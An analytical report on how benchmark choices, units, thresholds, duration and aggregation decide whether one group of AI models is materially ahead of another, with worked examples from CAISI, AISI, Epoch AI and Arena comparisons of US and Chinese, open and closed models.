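# Defining a Material Capability Gap Between AI Systems with Benchmarks: Thresholds, Duration and Aggregation

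## What a material capability gap is, and why it needs a definition

A material capability gap between AI systems is a difference in what they can do that is large enough to change somebody's decision. People look for such gaps between companies, between countries, and between models anyone can download and models that stay on their developers' servers. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics written by PhD-level experts, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 problems from real software projects, and the score depends on how many of the relevant checks the repaired code passes.

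Benchmark scores often show a detectable difference between two models, meaning one that is probably not due to chance. That difference may still be too small for anyone to act on, in which case it is not material.

### Open and closed models, frontiers, gaps and lags

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or the developer's partners. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It explains that the distinction matters for safety because the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model, whereas a developer who publishes the weights permanently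 gives up those options. Publishing the weights is also not enough to make a model open source. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires.

The frontier of a group of models is the best score that any of them has reached by a given date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, defines the frontier similarly, as the highest-scoring model "publicly or commercially available" when each study ran its tests. It uses scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. Limiting the frontier to available models matters because companies may have stronger models that outsiders cannot test.

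On a chart of scores against dates, each group's frontier is a staircase that stays flat until the group releases something better, then steps up. The capability gap on a given date is the vertical distance between two groups' staircases. The lag is the horizontal distance, which is the time since the leading group first scored at least as high as the trailing group does on that date.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in both points and days as of 3 December 2026, using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a gap of 31 points. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the lag was 93 days. The lag had been 64 days on 4 November, when Kimi's weights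 came out, and it grew by a day for each of the 29 days that passed without a better open model.

So the two measures respond to different events. A new closed model at the top widens the gap overnight and leaves this kind of lag untouched, while a quiet month for everyone lengthens the lag by a month and does nothing to the gap. It helps to give both, as Epoch AI did for January to May 2026, when open-weight models trailed by 8 ECI points and four months on average. (Published lags for 2026 disagree, running from about three months to seven.)

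When a gap closes, people tend to conclude that the capability has diffused, that is, spread from the first system that had it. The word has several senses:

- Diffusion to other developers means that a second company can build a model which does what the first company's model does.
- Diffusion to other countries means that somebody abroad can build one.
- Diffusion to ordinary hardware means that the capability runs on machines people already own, such as the consumer graphics cards that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks.
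- Diffusion to users means that people take the capability up, for which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats download counts as a sign.

### Who needs an answer

Export controls on chips or models are meant to keep another country behind, so officials who judge them have to know how far behind it is and whether the gap is growing. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap matters "because it changes who controls the future". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models against American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

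The same question underlies domestic rules. Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Reviewing only closed models is easiest to defend if open models trail by a margin that matters.

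Whether a capability gap is material matters to developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Withholding a model causes little delay if the people it would keep out can already get something as good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a cost-benefit model of that decision, therefore distinguishes the lag between release dates, the time a particular actor needs to find a substitute, and the attacks or defences that people actually deploy. A company may also make its own conduct depend on its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The pledge lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", so its duration depends largely on what counts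 as "significant".

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for people who defend computer networks, because they can use the best closed models before similar attacking skill becomes available without safeguards. On its cyber tests, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, which is how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now. Defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, and scaling01 rightly separates the two measures because the second is a forecast. AISI similarly cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

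Buyers weigh a difference in score against a difference in price. Mozilla found that the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and wrote in the heading for this finding that open models had "caught up". That may be a fair description for a firm that wants routine office work done, but it would be a poor guide for the network defender.

Finally, forecasters need a question that somebody can settle. Dborin based the forecast in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* on a plot of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. On the named day, Raschka found the open-weight leader 93 days behind on the same firm's Progress Index. The forecast failed if "frontier" means level with the best closed model on the Progress Index. A judge who used the Intelligence Index, or who accepted a three-month lag as near enough, might rule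 differently, and the title alone is not enough to determine which ruling is right.

### No standard definition exists

No government, standards body or evaluator appears to have adopted a standard definition of a material capability gap. Official documents express the idea with words such as "similar" and "significant" but don't define how large the gap must be.

European law comes nearest to defining such a gap. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. Read literally, this covers models at the frontier and excludes those some way below it, but the Act does not specify how far below. In practice it relies on training compute, an input that is easier to measure than capabilities, and presumes that a model is covered if it took more than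 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the accompanying safety code worried that this threshold might soon no longer single out the few models it was meant for.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), includes a comparison of benchmark scores. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". A developer whose model qualifies can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. The glossary also refers to "materially similar capabilities", but the Code gives no number for either this phrase or the "negligible" margin. It also allows developers to disregard minor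 capability gains that bring no material increase in risk, so "material" there describes the risk and only indirectly the score. The test is designed to establish that two models are similar rather than that one group leads another.

American practice is no more exact. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models and "similar" to an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.6. It included error bars, which help a reader judge whether a difference is detectable, but the body of the assessment doesn't define how large a difference can be before two models stop being "similar". Anthropic's appendix on competitors likewise gives no measure of a significant lead.

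### Six choices

Anyone who wants to turn "materially ahead" into a claim that others can check has to settle six things.

1. The systems: which models stand for each side, in which version, with what settings and available to whom. CAISI ran its capability tests on closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public cannot use those versions.
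2. The tests. In CAISI's results GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 1.5 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 38.4 on PortBench, a non-public test of translating software from one programming language to another.
3. The unit, which may be percentage points, points on an index, odds of success or months. To get months from a single test, the forum post *How far behind are open models?* marks off score levels, mostly five percentage points apart, and counts the time between the first closed and the first open model to cross each one. The unit can decide the long-run answer too. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that under their model of steadily growing compute, any score with an upper limit must eventually show the leader and the follower converging, while some measures without a limit show a lasting gap.
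4. The threshold, or the size of difference at or above which the gap counts as material.
5. The duration, or how long the difference must last before it counts as sustained. Mozilla observes that the gap "resets every release cycle", so a single day's reading may catch one side just before a launch.
6. The rule for combining results when the tests disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis rescales four benchmarks so that the best result of each era equals 100 and takes a plain average. The ECI instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model. A third possibility is to demand a lead on every test.

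A hypothetical pair of models shows how much the choice of threshold, duration and aggregation matters. Model A, which is closed, comes out on 1 May, and Model B, which is open-weight, comes out on 1 June. On a public coding test, A scores 80% and B scores 70%. They score 94% and 93% on a public science test, and 60% and 40% on a private software test. An older closed model had already matched B's scores on 1 February. On 1 September, B's developer releases a successor that equals A on all three tests.

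Suppose an analyst wants to know whether A is well ahead of B. The analyst runs both models at their highest settings on all three tests, measures the differences in percentage points, averages them, and calls the gap material if the average is at least 10 points and lasts at least two months. The differences are 10, 1 and 20 points, so the average is 10.3, and it lasts three months. By this definition, A is well ahead. Each of the following variations changes one of these six choices and keeps the other five, except that a new unit also needs its own threshold.

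| Choice | What changes | Result | Is A well ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Both models get the same budget per task, and A's scores drop to 74%, 93% and 52% | Average gap of 5.3 points | No |
| Tests | Public tests only | Average gap of 5.5 points | No |
| Unit | Months of lag on 1 June, with a threshold of six | Lag of four months | No |
| Threshold | 15 points instead of 10 | Average gap of 10.3 points | No |
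| Duration | Six months instead of two | Gap lasts three months | No |
| Combining | At least 10 points on every test | Science gap of 1 point | No |

Each change reverses the verdict on its own, and none of the alternatives is unusual. Two analysts could therefore agree on every measurement of the same models and still reach opposite verdicts. Even if they agreed on five of the six choices, the remaining one could reverse the verdict.

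Something close to this happened in July 2026 with Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, which suggests parity or better. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent and none tested cyber skills, used the ECI instead, and concluded that Chinese models had not caught up. Moonshot chose its tests and scaling01 chose its index when both could already see many scores. An analyst who has seen the scores can usually find a reasonable-looking definition to support either verdict, which is a good reason to write down all six choices before the results come in.

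## Choosing the systems and the tests

The choice of systems and tests can decide which side is ahead before anyone applies a threshold. In spring 2026, this choice produced two very different lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with one about eight months old.

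### Which models count

CAISI compared the most capable "publicly released" models of each country, which leaves out models the companies were still testing internally. That suits a question about what people can use, but it can mislead about what each country can build. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in June and releases it in July, the lag is three months by release date and five by completion date. Outsiders rarely learn completion dates, so most definitions will have to use release dates and should be presented only as comparisons of released models.

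Preview models are a borderline case. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included Anthropic's Mythos Preview alongside Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which CAISI gave as examples of publicly released models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, 35.8 points behind Mythos Preview and 19.3 behind GPT-5.5. With a threshold of 25 points, the gap on this test is material only if the preview counts.

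The measured gap also depends on which company represents each side. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that when Moonshot launched the model in October 2026, it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. An analyst who used OpenAI to represent the United States would have found no American lead on that index, which is a good reason to use the best score from any American company.

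Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and scheduled the weights for 4 November, so it was a closed model for twelve days. Raschka's lag for open-weight models stood at 64 days when the weights came out, but would have been 52 days if counted to the service launch. The weights' release date is the right date for comparing open-weight with closed models. The service launch is better for comparing China with the United States, because a Chinese company had built the model by then.

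One model name can also cover several versions and settings. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists four scores that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, and they span 22 percentage points. The preview version scored 37.7% without tools and 48.2% with them. A later version, labelled 0813, scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them.

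Reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model writes out before it answers, has a similar effect. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the smaller V4 Flash does about as well as V4 Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. CAISI ran the models at high settings ("xhigh" for OpenAI's, "max" for Anthropic's and DeepSeek's). This comes close to comparing the best each model can do, though the settings may differ in cost.

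CAISI switches off the system-level safeguards on closed American models when it tests them. This makes sense for judging how far Chinese developers have got, but it may overstate how much more a closed model would help an ordinary attacker, because the public version can block the attacker's requests. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks.

### Test conditions

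For long tasks, evaluators connect a model to agent software, often called a scaffold, which gives it instructions and tools. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. When CAISI tested both models on that benchmark, GPT-5 scored 63.0% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2%, a smaller difference than the largest scaffold effect for either model.

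CAISI gives every model the same scaffold, but this isn't necessarily neutral. Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI's runs gave 74% and 79%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budgets. V4 Pro seems to have lost more than six points under CAISI's conditions, and Opus less than two. Using the best agent software for each model would show more of what it can do, but would make it hard to separate the model's contribution from the software's.

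A token budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can read and write. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens on PortBench and on its cyber test CTF-Archive, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. It counted output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. Giving every model the same budget can favour concise models, since a wordy one may run out before it finishes.

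Even the wording of a prompt can change the measured gap between two systems. For the mathematics tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt supplied by the model's developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On one of those tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 1.4 points. If only GLM-5.2's score had dropped by 5–10%, the gap would have widened to between six and eleven points.

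Open-weight models are harder to test fairly because many firms host them and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short, and others rejected requests when busy. One ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so a model scored the same at all three levels. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so an evaluator who relies on them in launch week may understate an open model's capability when many people are comparing it. These results show what a careless evaluator would get, because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published scores.

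CAISI avoided the hosts by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled. It had less freedom with Kimi K3, which it tested before the weights were released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes its small selection of tests to how the model was hosted.

### Who picks the tests and who reports the scores

Analysts often limit a comparison to "major" benchmarks, but no one is responsible for deciding which those are. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The last two criteria conflict, because developers work hardest on the tests that everyone reports. The list also goes out of date. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the topics benchmarks focus on shift every 12 to 18 months. A usable definition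 could call a benchmark major if, say, at least three developers on each side reported it in the past year, and fix the list on a stated date.

A developer that chooses its own test can usually find one on which its model matches the leader. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model, highlights a score of 74.2% on the coding test Deep-SWE, just above the 74.0% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5. In the same table, the model scores 36.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Opus 5 scores 56.3%. DeepSeek published both results, but someone could claim parity by citing only the first.

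Developers' scores also tend to be higher than independent ones. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), compares 194 pairs of developer and outside scores, each pair for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 6.6. Donahue found no statistically significant difference in this gap between American and Chinese companies.

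Epoch AI found closer agreement on GPQA Diamond, where none of the published scores for the best models of eight developers, from 2023 to 2025, differed significantly from its own runs. The check was not very sensitive, since a difference of exactly five points would not have been significant for six of the eight models. Still, the seven scores that developers reported themselves were only about one point higher than Epoch AI's on average. GPQA Diamond needs no scaffold, which probably leaves developers less room to find favourable conditions. The five points are therefore an average over many tests, and subtracting them from every developer's score would be a mistake. They also don't show dishonesty, since a developer knows how to get the best out of its own model.

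If both systems' scores are equally inflated, the gap between them stays the same. Taking the two scores from different sources is riskier because it can change which system appears to be ahead. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by 1.6 points if DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro (80.6%) is compared with CAISI's score for Opus 4.6 (79%). V4 Pro trails by 0.2 points if both scores come from DeepSeek, and by five points if both come from CAISI.

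### Public and held-out questions

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Public benchmarks are the most exposed to this. OpenAI stopped using SWE-Bench Verified in February 2026, citing flawed tests and contamination in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then examined it for similar faults. Such a rise could come from better models, contamination or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

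A developer can also train towards a test without seeing its questions, by using practice tasks that resemble it. Lambert argues that Chinese companies can keep up on any test that can be turned into practice tasks, partly because they buy these tasks at a steep discount after the leading American companies have paid full price. He thinks the leading Chinese open models are slightly more focused on benchmarks than the leading closed American ones, but calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their success to that. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case public tests would understate the gap.

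Held-out questions are the usual remedy, and a separate study of 17 benchmarks found longer lags on private tests. But "held-out" is a matter of degree. CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services and runs Chinese open models on servers it controls, so its private questions leave its control only when it tests the American models. That doesn't mean anyone trained on them, but a careful definition would specify who has had access.

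### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), weighted the domains equally and used a statistical model to place all the AI systems on one scale. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

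CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's published results, in which V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the model's reasoning results suggest it trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", an admission that the Council on Foreign Relations also noted. Using that range, the developer's and evaluator's estimates differed by two to five months rather than six.

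CAISI took some steps to head off the charge that it picked tests to suit the result. It says it committed to its overall suite in advance. Two of the nine benchmarks, its own PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, were held out. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract reasoning tasks from the ARC Prize Foundation, and a few third parties may have seen the semi-private part. CAISI also reran GPQA Diamond and got 90%, close to DeepSeek's published score of 90.1%, so a gross error in running the model is unlikely.

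The long lag depends heavily on three tests. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, and was within five points of it, sometimes ahead, on the other six. Without those three, CAISI's results would look much like DeepSeek's. Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek trained towards the public tests. But PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 differ from the public tests in subject as well as in secrecy, so V4 Pro may just be worse at those kinds of work. Telling these explanations apart would require new, unpublished questions of the same kind as the public ones.

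The check on GPQA Diamond also covers less than it may seem to. PortBench and CTF-Archive run through a scaffold and GPQA Diamond doesn't. On SWE-Bench Verified, a scaffolded test that both DeepSeek and CAISI ran, CAISI's score was more than six points lower. A poor fit between V4 Pro and CAISI's generic scaffold could therefore account for part of the eight months. (CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score from a subset of the tasks.)

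### Whether to trust a private test

Critics objected that outsiders cannot inspect the private tests. The Hacker News commenter ollin thought V4 Pro was probably well tuned for public benchmarks and less capable on held-out tasks, but also offered a less charitable reading, that "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". An evaluator can unintentionally bias a result by overlooking bugs that hurt some models more than others, and ollin would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

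The suspicion has some basis. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates".

ollin counted CTF-Archive as private, but CAISI describes it as public. ARC-AGI-2 comes from an outside foundation, and V4 Pro also did badly on it. Import AI (2026) reports that Britain's AISI, using 70 narrow cyber tests of its own, placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That supports a lag of five months or more in cyber skills, though AISI works closely with CAISI and the result covers only one domain. CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese models, including that V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the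 closest American model on price and performance.

None of this lets an outsider check PortBench, the test on which the objection is strongest. CAISI could answer most of the objection without revealing the questions if it published a few sample tasks and the complete record of some runs, publicly registered its list of tests before each evaluation, and let an evaluator from a third country run the suite. Until it does something like this, the eight-month figure is good evidence that the developer's benchmarks overstated V4 Pro's capabilities, but weaker evidence of how much they did.

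### Before and after V4 Pro

CAISI has changed its tests from one evaluation to the next, which makes its results hard to read as a trend.

| Chinese models tested | Published | Benchmarks of capability | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 13, from a suite of public and private tests | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8, public | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agent tasks |
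| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9, two of them held-out | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9, one of them held-out | Similar to a US model from 6 months before its release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | A few cyber tests, public and private | "Significantly below" the best models |

The report on Kimi K2 Thinking gave no lag in months and no combined score, so readers had to weigh the tests themselves. K2 Thinking scored 33.5 points below GPT-5 on the cyber test Cybench and 1.3 points above it on a set of mathematics problems. If CAISI had used the same design for V4 Pro, it would not have reported a headline lag of eight months.

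GLM-5.2's lag of about six months, compared with V4 Pro's eight, may reflect a change in tests rather than an improvement. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench. On PortBench, which CAISI kept, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, too close to rank them. CAISI's findings again differed from the developer's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

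The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July, appears to be CAISI's latest on a Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2% and leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, describes those American models as unnamed. Readers who don't know which models an average includes can't tell whether it covers the ones they are asking about.

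### How much the national gap varies

On the same day, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May. Bloomberg's analysts pointed to general rankings such as LiveBench, while CAISI and AISI were testing K3's ability to attack computers. Both results can be right, even though they suggest very different US leads.

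The choice of index can also change the apparent trend. CAISI's chart accompanying the V4 Pro evaluation shows the United States widening its lead over China, while The Decoder noted that the Intelligence Index shows a fairly steady gap.

The SPAR project compared three combined measures as of February 2026 and found gaps between the United States and China ranging from 1.4% to 6.8%. The Intelligence Index gave 6.8%, the ECI gave 3–5%, and a scale that Donahue fitted only to third-party scores gave 1.4%. Donahue attributes the small figure to the absence of inflated self-reported scores. But the same project found that American and Chinese developers inflate their scores by similar amounts. If so, this can't be the whole explanation, because removing equal inflation from both sides doesn't change the gap. The choice of benchmarks probably accounts for some of the spread.

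Some of it may come from expressing the gap as a percentage. Epoch AI set the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and says the scale is arbitrary. A model five points below GPT-5 is 3.3% behind on that scale. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same model would be 10% behind.

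## What a difference in score means

A test scored from 0 to 100% has a fixed zero, so an analyst can't shrink a gap by shifting the scale. But the same two scores can look close or far apart, depending on whether the analyst subtracts them, compares their error rates or converts them to odds.

### Percentage points and saturation

Subtracting one score from the other gives a gap in percentage points. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, used this unit to describe how Chinese models caught up during 2024. At the end of 2023, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 17.5 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and by 24.3 points on MATH, a set of competition math problems. A year later, the leads were 0.3 and 1.6 points.

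The American models had little room left to improve on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, so no later model could beat it by more than 13.6 points, and the record at the end of 2024 was 92.3%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum, which shrinks the differences between them. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a summary of the same survey, named MMLU as an example. On a saturated benchmark, the leader can keep improving with little change in its score, while a follower's score can keep rising until it also nears the maximum.

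Saturation doesn't explain the whole change, because the best Chinese score on MMLU rose from about 70% to 92%, a large improvement. But American models may have meanwhile pulled ahead in ways that MMLU could not measure. MMMU, a harder test with questions about images, left more room for higher scores, and the American lead on it fell only from 13.5 points to 8.1. This is weak evidence at best, because Chinese developers may just have been weaker at images.

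### Errors

Near the top of a scale, comparing error rates is often more informative than comparing scores. If two models score 96% and 98%, the two-point gap means the better one makes half as many errors. If they score 50% and 52%, the same gap means it makes only 4% fewer.

Comparing error rates also shows a real convergence on MMLU. At the end of 2023, the best American model led the best Chinese model by 17.5 points. The American model scored at least as high as GPT-4, so the Chinese model made at least 2.3 times as many errors. At the end of 2024, the best Chinese model made about 4% more errors than the best American one (error rates of 8.0% and 7.7%).

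But faulty questions can also hide a difference in errors, and critics have found mistakes in MMLU. Suppose the answer key were wrong on 6% of questions and both models lost the marks for all of them. The models' own errors would then be 2.0% and 1.7% of questions, so the Chinese model would be making 18% more of them.

The ratio of error rates is a poor measure of the gap between models on very hard tests. If one model solves 5% of the problems and another solves 1%, their error rates are 95% and 99%, which are almost equal, although the first model solves five times as many problems.

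### Odds and log-odds

Odds treat the two ends of the scale alike. If a model succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are

odds = p / (1 − p)

and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Tripling the odds always adds 1.10 to the log-odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on where the model starts.

| Success rate | Odds | Odds after tripling | New success rate | Gain in points |
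|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 98% | 49 | 147 | 99.3% | 1.3 |

An analyst who measures gaps in log-odds therefore treats a 1.3-point lead at the top of a test as equal to a 25-point lead in the middle.

The choice of unit can change the direction of a trend. On MMMU, Google's Gemini scored 59.4% at the end of 2023, and OpenAI's o1, the best model of 2024, scored 78.2%. If Stanford's comparison used these two as the leading American models, the best Chinese models scored 45.9% and 70.1%.

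| American lead on MMMU | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Chinese errors for each American error | 1.33 | 1.37 |

The lead shrank by 40% in points and by about 22% in log-odds, but grew slightly when measured in errors. Depending on the measure, someone could truthfully report that China was catching up quickly, slowly or not at all.

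Log-odds exaggerate small differences near a perfect score. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 right to 99 doubles the odds, so one lucky guess can look like a major advance. A model that answers everything correctly has infinite odds. Scores on multiple-choice tests also need to be corrected for guessing. With five options per question, random guessing scores about 20%, so a score of 60% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and the corrected odds are 1 instead of 1.5.

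### Arena ratings

Some comparisons have no answer key. On Arena, a public website, users type a request, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena's *FAQ* explains that it turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to the Elo system used in chess. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the site, the probability that model A beats model B depends on their ratings R as follows:

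P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 191 points means odds of three to one, so Arena points are log-odds in another unit. The number 400 comes from chess. University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, traces it to Arpad Elo, who wanted a 200-point lead, the width of a "class" of American players, to mean winning roughly 75% of the time. Since chess games can be drawn, University at Buffalo prefers to call this percentage an expected score, with a draw worth half a win. The same caution applies to Arena because voters can declare a tie.

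Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) relied on Arena for its finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". It put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. The best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, and the formula gives

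P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.80) = 55.6%

So Opus would win about five comparisons for every four it lost.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464. Like a percentage gap on the ECI, it depends on an arbitrary zero. Arena adds 1,000 to every rating so that the numbers resemble chess ratings, and describes this as "a purely cosmetic transformation". If it added another 1,000, the American lead would fall to 1.6%. If it added nothing, the ratings would be 503 and 464, and the lead would be 8.4%. Opus would win 55.6% of comparisons in all three cases.

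Stanford HAI also noted that the gap had stayed "in the single digits" over the previous year. A single-digit percentage lead can still mean quite lopsided results. With the Chinese model at 1,464, a 10% lead would be 146 points, enough for the American model to win 70% of comparisons.

Stanford HAI described two gaps of similar size in opposite ways. It said that the gap between the United States and China had "closed", which is arguably fair for a win rate of 55.6%, at least for people choosing a chatbot. In the same report, it said that the gap between closed and open-weight models had "reopened", and that gap was 49 points, which means a win rate of 57.0%. Both gaps had grown from almost nothing. The first had been 5 points in February 2025, and the second had been 7 points in August 2024.

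The size of the American lead in February 2025 is uncertain. The 2025 edition put it at 23 points, a win rate of 53.3%, while the 2026 edition put it at 5 points, a win rate of 50.7%. The later figure comes from Arena's historical ratings with "style control", which adjusts for features such as the length and formatting of a reply. This adjustment may explain some of the difference. By either figure, the lead was larger in March 2026 than in February 2025.

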